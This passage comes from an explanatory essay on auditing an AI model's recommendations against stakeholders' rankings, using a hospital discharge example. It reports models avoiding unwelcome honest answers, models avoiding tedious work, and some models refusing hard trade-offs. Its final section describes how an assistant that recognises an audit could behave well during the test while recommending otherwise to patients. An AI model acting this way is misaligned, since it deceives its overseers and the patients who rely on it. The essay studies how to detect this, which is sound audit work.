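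For the questions, models with higher general capability were less likely to make three choices that formed a circle, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the circles came from a habit of favouring the option in one position. If the options are in random order, a model that always picks the first one is in effect choosing at random, and three random choices form a circle a quarter of the time. Excluding the models with a strong habit of this kind left 14 models and a correlation of −0.60. For the professional tasks, the same exclusion left 13 models and a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

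*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* examines more closely where inconsistency comes from. It covers seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, people in a runaway-car dilemma, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs, and the models saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

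Si's basic model places all the options on one scale and treats inconsistent choices as noise around that single ranking. The choice frequencies of all seven language models departed from it by more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

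The researchers then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ranking and its own rate of random answers. They report the effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings have equal weight and about 1.4 if the weights are 90% and 10%. On the runaway-car dilemmas, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 and 4.9 for a small version of DeepSeek R1, compared with 2.6 for human participants.

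An auditor shouldn't read these numbers as counts of stakeholders. Describing OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations took 4.9 rankings, even though that question has one correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. The method also became less accurate at five rankings on simulated data, so the highest counts are the least certain. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking had nearly all the weight but the choices were still inconsistent, so something besides a mixture of rankings must be causing the inconsistency.

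Models choose more consistently when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive. All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so a client could end up with a different investment from the same menu depending on which company's model they used. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and investments described by two numbers are much easier to compare than discharge plans.

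### How close these tests come to an audit

None of these studies ran the full audit, in which several people rank the options and a researcher compares one model's choices with all of their rankings. Buchanan and Foster's dominance test comes closest. An investment with a lower return and a higher risk than another is worse both for a client who cares only about return and for one who cares only about risk. The models rejected such options, as an assistant serving both clients should. But the two clients are imaginary, and their rankings are taken directly from the listed returns and risks.

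The diagnosis study gave each model one set of costs at a time, so no model had to reconcile a patient's costs with a manager's. The runaway-car study included human answers, but it pooled them and inferred the rankings from them.

An audit would also have to allow for the AI system's own preferences, as Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model does. Wang and colleagues found several such preferences in language models. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models were more likely to choose the short one if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative. The difference was larger for more capable models. An assistant with this aversion to tedious work might recommend plan B because plan A requires a long referral form, although nobody on the ward ranks plans by their paperwork.

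All 20 models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The researchers estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. They didn't test medical advice, but an auditor could check for the same tendency by including a plan that the assistant can recommend only by giving the patient bad news.

### Answers that were not on the menu

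The methods for splitting a record into rankings assume that the assistant chose from the menu the auditor wrote down. A language model may misread the menu or name something that was not on it. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal, because the AI interprets "economics" more broadly than the person does.

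In their model, the AI turns the real menu S into an interpreted menu I(S), then picks its favourite from that. They make one assumption about the misreading: if one menu contains another, the interpreted versions do too. Suppose the assistant has the patient's ranking of A, B and C, but an out-of-date list makes it read A as B, B as C and C as A:

| Real menu | Menu as the assistant reads it | Recommendation |
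|---|---|---|
| A, B | B, C | B |
| A, C | A, B | A |
| B, C | A, C | A, which is not available |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A |

The assistant has exactly the same preferences as the patient but a bad list, so an auditor who saw the first row would wrongly conclude that they disagree.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. If the assistant reads A and B correctly but takes C for another copy of B, it recommends A whenever A is available and B from the menu of B and C, just as the patient would. These recommendations don't show where the assistant ranks C, because it never considers C. It might rank C first, and once someone corrected the list, it would then recommend C whenever C was available.

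The error would show up only on a menu offering C alone, where the assistant would recommend B. Menus with one option show how the assistant reads each plan. For the hospital, they add four menus to the original eleven.

Kops and Tsakas also show how to test a record while allowing for misreadings. If the assistant chooses y from one menu and x from a larger menu that includes everything on the first, we rank x above y, because they assume the assistant still had y in mind when it chose x. If these comparisons never form a circle, some ranking and some misreading explain the record. The hospital's circular record fails this test if the assistant also recommends A, B and C correctly when each is the only plan. Choosing C from A and C then puts C above A, and the other two pairs put B above C and A above B.

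The assumption may not hold for long menus, because an assistant that notices C in a list of three plans might overlook it in a list of thirty. Without the assumption, a supplier could attribute almost any choice to misreading. Kops and Tsakas prove that if the AI may overlook options in any pattern, every record in which it always chose from the menu fits every possible ranking.

An off-menu answer can also slip through the dominated-choice test. If no nurse is free, the menu is B, C and D. If the assistant recommends A anyway, the auditor will find no witness against it, because the patient prefers A to everything on the menu. She should therefore check that the plan was available before she looks for a witness, and keep a separate entry for each kind of answer:

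| Answer to the menu of B, C and D | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| "C" | A choice of C, which she then tests for a witness |
| "A" | An off-menu answer, which counts as a failure of its own |
| "B or C" | Two acceptable plans, which belong in a full-set record |
| "I can't decide that" | A refusal |
| "I'll pick at random: D" | A choice of D, with the assistant's remark |

Suppose the assistant answers C in 80 of 100 runs, answers A in 12 and refuses in 8. If the auditor keeps only the valid choices, she will report that every recommendation passed. She should report that 80% of runs passed, 12% gave A and 8% were refusals.

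Repeating the question until the assistant gives a valid answer hides the same information. Seror allowed three attempts and then marked the round as missing. The two highest-scoring models in his survey were missing 27 and 22 of their 160 rounds. His random simulations left out the same rounds, which makes the comparison fair. But if a model refuses the hardest trade-offs, its record covers only the easier ones.

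An assistant may occasionally give an answer that isn't on the menu even when it has read the menu correctly. A language model picks its next word by a Luce rule over its whole vocabulary, so every word has some chance unless the software blocks it. Buchanan and Foster therefore measure the total probability of the available options. An auditor who can't see the probabilities can check the assistant's reading by asking it to repeat the menu before it chooses. This changes the prompt, so she should also run the menu without that request.

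### Wording, order and recognising a test

The order in which options are listed can affect a model's choice more than their content does. Wang and colleagues call a model strongly biased if, when it likes two options equally, it would pick the one in a particular position at least 76% of the time. Suppose an assistant with a 76% bias towards the first position would otherwise choose plan A, which the patient prefers, over plan B 60% of the time. It chooses A 83% of the time when A is listed first and 32% of the time when B is. An auditor who always listed the plans alphabetically would mistake this bias for obedience to the patient.

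An auditor can present every pair of plans in both orders and shuffle longer lists. If the plans' letter labels might also affect the choice, she can assign them at random. Averaging over the orders gives a fairer estimate of what the assistant prefers, but she should also report the difference between orders, because on the ward the assistant sees each patient's plans in only one order.

An extra option can also affect a model's preferences without being chosen. Buchanan and Foster found that adding an investment worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other. It rarely changed which one the model preferred, unless the model had been close to indifferent. A dominated-choice test should therefore be less sensitive to such additions than a count of how often each stakeholder gets her way.

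Many models can also tell when someone is testing them. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, but consider it less serious than in most evaluations because the models had to do the tasks they chose and couldn't easily tell which choice a tester would want. These reasons mostly don't apply on the ward. The assistant doesn't have to live with the discharge plan, and if D is last on all three forms, it can easily tell that the auditor doesn't want it to choose D.

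An assistant that recognised the test could avoid D during the test and still recommend it to patients. To check for this, the auditor can rerun menus from the hospital's log in their original wording and order, and compare the results with what the assistant recommended at the time. She can then add the three rankings and a notice that this is an audit, and see whether the recommendations change.
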